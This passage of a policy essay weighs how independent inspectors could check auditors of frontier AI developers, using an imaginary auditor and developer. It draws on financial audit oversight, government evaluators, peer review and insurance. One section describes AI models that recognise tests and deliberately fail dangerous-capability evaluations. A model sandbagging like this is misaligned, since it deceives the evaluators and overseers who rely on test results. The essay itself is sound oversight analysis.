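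Pell's audit, like a financial audit, could be deficient even if Wray's weights were safe. In this case the inspector has also found a real weakness and should tell Wray immediately. The public report on Pell could wait until Wray fixes the weakness, but only up to a fixed deadline, so that Wray could not keep the report secret by delaying the fix.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An inspection of Pell's quality control would also check how much Pell depends on Wray's fees. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. If Pell audited all six companies in the White House agreement for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide 16.7% of its income, and Pell would need a seventh client to get below 15%. Pell could take on other work, but consulting for the same developers would create the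 conflict that Andersen had at Enron.

According to Politico, Anthropic has drafted a bill under which developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours.

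The payment rule is necessary but too weak, because Pell could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues make the same objection. They discuss having insurers or business customers pay, or having a regulator pay from a common pool, perhaps funded by an industry levy. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. But they wanted progress by the end of 2026, when the six companies are also due to have hired their auditors.

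A common pool seems best if whoever runs it also assigns the auditors, so that Wray could not replace Pell after a bad report. The inspection body should probably not assign them, because criticising Pell's audit would then mean admitting that it had chosen badly. A separate office could choose from the auditors the inspection body had accredited.

Many experts also have personal ties to the developers because they used to work for them and still own shares in them. The paper would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a developer from leading its audit, and would require waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. If the wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

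### How AI differs from finance

Hale, the imaginary audit firm, performed 1,000 audits a year, so most were not inspected. If only six frontier AI developers had annual audits, inspectors could review every one. They might also notice a weakness that all six developers shared, such as reliance on the same faulty security software, even if each audit met the standard.

With only six audits, a deficiency rate would mean very little. One deficient audit would give a rate of 17%, and a second, perhaps a borderline case, would double it. Publishing each finding and its severity would be more useful. Calling a developer "Issuer A" would not protect its identity either, because readers would have only six companies to guess from.

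Developers can change a model, its safety filters or the tools it can use at any time, so an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The PCAOB published its latest report on KPMG more than a year and a half after many of the accounts it covered. A report on Pell that took this long would probably describe systems that Wray no longer used.

Inspectors would need to start during the audit or soon after it. They would also need a record of the exact model and settings that Pell tested. Keeping an old model so that the tests can be repeated creates one more copy of the weights to protect, so that copy should stay on Wray's secure servers.

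Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. There is no agreed definition of "material" yet, and Wray would have a reason to call its changes minor.

**Models that recognise tests.** An AI model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas a bank balance does not change because an auditor is looking at it. Suppose Pell gives Wray's model 100 hacking tasks and it fails them all. The inspector repeats the tasks and gets the same result. This would be reassuring in a financial audit, but the model may have recognised both tests and failed on purpose.

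The inspector would need other kinds of evidence, for example from studying the model's inner workings or training a copy of it to try harder. The test questions also need protection, because if Wray had trained the model to refuse those 100 tasks, repeating them would show little about how it handles others. Auditors can add unusual markers to their questions, which could later help show whether the developer had trained on those questions.

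**Immature standards.** Financial auditors have had detailed standards for decades, whereas AI evaluators have AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". Inspectors could fault Pell for hiding a refusal of access, but they would find it harder to fault Pell for doing too little testing when experts disagree about how much is enough.

Giving several auditors the same evidence and having them judge it separately would show how much they disagree. If ten auditors received Pell's evidence and five accepted Wray's claim, the standard would need to be improved before anyone punished Pell.

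Inspecting Pell thoroughly would mean letting more people see how Wray protects its weights, and those people could leak what they learn. People who worked at the PCAOB leaked inspection lists to KPMG. To reduce this risk, inspectors could work on Wray's premises, use computers that Wray monitors, and each see only part of the sensitive material. But the weakness may lie in how the parts fit together, so at least one senior inspector should see all of it.

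Secure computing systems might eventually let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues reported that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

### Government evaluators and public testing

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts this with the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, which rely on independent verification organisations.

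The draft's sponsors want to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", as one of them put it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

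Government evaluators would solve the payment problem, since Wray could not choose or replace them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this matters. The Federal Aviation Administration let some of Boeing's own employees certify parts of the plane on its behalf. In surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from Boeing's managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

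The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five developers, having the government assess them directly could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also warns about a plan that would let developers release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline, because an understaffed agency could then do little to stop a release.

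Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts or adapt quickly enough, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. Their concern about staffing is reasonable, but it applies to a private inspection body too. The concern about power is more specific to government. An agency that tests models and can block their release could favour certain companies, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

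Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, propose dividing AI auditing between public and private bodies. They compared nine existing oversight systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the dangers were greater, the information was more sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry.

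They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to the models' inner workings. Private auditors could audit governance and security and run tests that don't require this access, under public oversight. They estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this.

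The comparison describes how other industries are organised, but does not measure which arrangements prevent more accidents. The division still makes sense for tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon, because the test questions can be dangerous. It is less convincing for security audits like Pell's, which would generally go to private firms under the paper's division, because details of how Wray guards its weights are about as sensitive as anything a developer has.

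Government evaluators would need inspection too. They can test the wrong system or accept a weak explanation, as Pell did, and an agency has little reason to publicise its own mistakes. The same inspection body could repeat some of the government's tests, provided it didn't answer to the agency that ran them.

### Accreditation, peer review and insurance

Accreditation is the least demanding alternative. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for AI auditors and additional ones for areas such as biosecurity and information security. These qualifications would help developers avoid unqualified auditors, but they cannot show whether a qualified auditor did a particular job well. For example, Pell's staff could all have passed their exams and still not have asked about the research servers.

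Peer review goes further, and AI developers already rely on it indirectly. Some commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data and systems. Other accountants periodically review the firms that write these reports.

Peer review is cheap and uses people who know the work. It also resembles the system under which Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review, and with only a handful of AI auditors, rivals would soon be reviewing each other. It could still help as a temporary measure if someone other than the auditors chose the reviewers and published their findings. In any case, a SOC 2 report on Wray would not settle its claim about weights, because outside checks of AI-specific security problems are much less developed than ordinary security audits.

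Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. An insurer could charge Wray more if Pell had a poor inspection record, or it could choose Wray's auditor itself.

However, an insurer cares only about the losses it has to pay. If its policy pays up to $500 million and a stolen model causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1% of the cost. It would have good reason to check for risks of common, moderate losses, but much less reason to check for catastrophic ones. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

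None of the three bills before Congress appears to create a separate body to inspect auditors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes an earlier draft of one bill, from June, that required outside audits of large developers and let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards. Standards would help, but someone would still have to check whether auditors met them.

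### Capture, scarce experts and frozen checklists

Critics could fairly doubt that any such body would stay independent. It would oversee a few auditors of a few very rich companies, and many of the people involved would know each other. Politicians could also weaken it, as happened to the PCAOB when the SEC replaced all but one of its board members.

Having several governments appoint the board would help protect it from political pressure, but only if no single government could remove members or cut off its funding. Governments might also disagree about a finding, or refuse to let foreign officials see a domestic company's secrets, and the board would need national laws that let it fine anyone. A more practical start would be one country's body with fixed terms for board members, a levy that politicians could not easily cut, and a few foreign members. The body should also publish its reasons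 for dropping or softening a finding, which the PCAOB does not do.

The shortage of experts is a serious problem for audits but a smaller one for inspections. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, so hiring an inspector might mean one fewer auditor. But METR's project at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so inspecting six audits a year in the same depth would take 168, or about four full-time staff. Even five times as much work would need fewer than 20. Four people cannot cover biology, hacking and corporate governance, so the body would have to borrow specialists. The paper suggests training academic researchers to help.

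The objection that standards would become rigid checklists is harder to answer. AI can change greatly within months, while official standards often take years to revise. If Pell knew that inspectors would look for a signed export policy, it would keep one on file. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixed goals with flexible methods. The standard might require Pell to establish whether one employee could steal the weights, without prescribing the test.

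This flexibility makes it easier for developers to look for a lenient auditor, and for an auditor to defend a weak test as a matter of judgement. Re-performance limits both, because Pell's conclusion has to hold up when someone else tries to disprove it.

The inspection body could also test auditors without relying on their files. It could tell a few people at Wray, create an unauthorised account there with access to a dummy set of weights, and see whether Pell found it. If the body planted ten such flaws across the six developers and the auditors found three, that would be direct evidence of how much they miss. However, auditors might learn to look for the kinds of flaw inspectors tend to plant, and inspectors can plant only flaws they have thought of.
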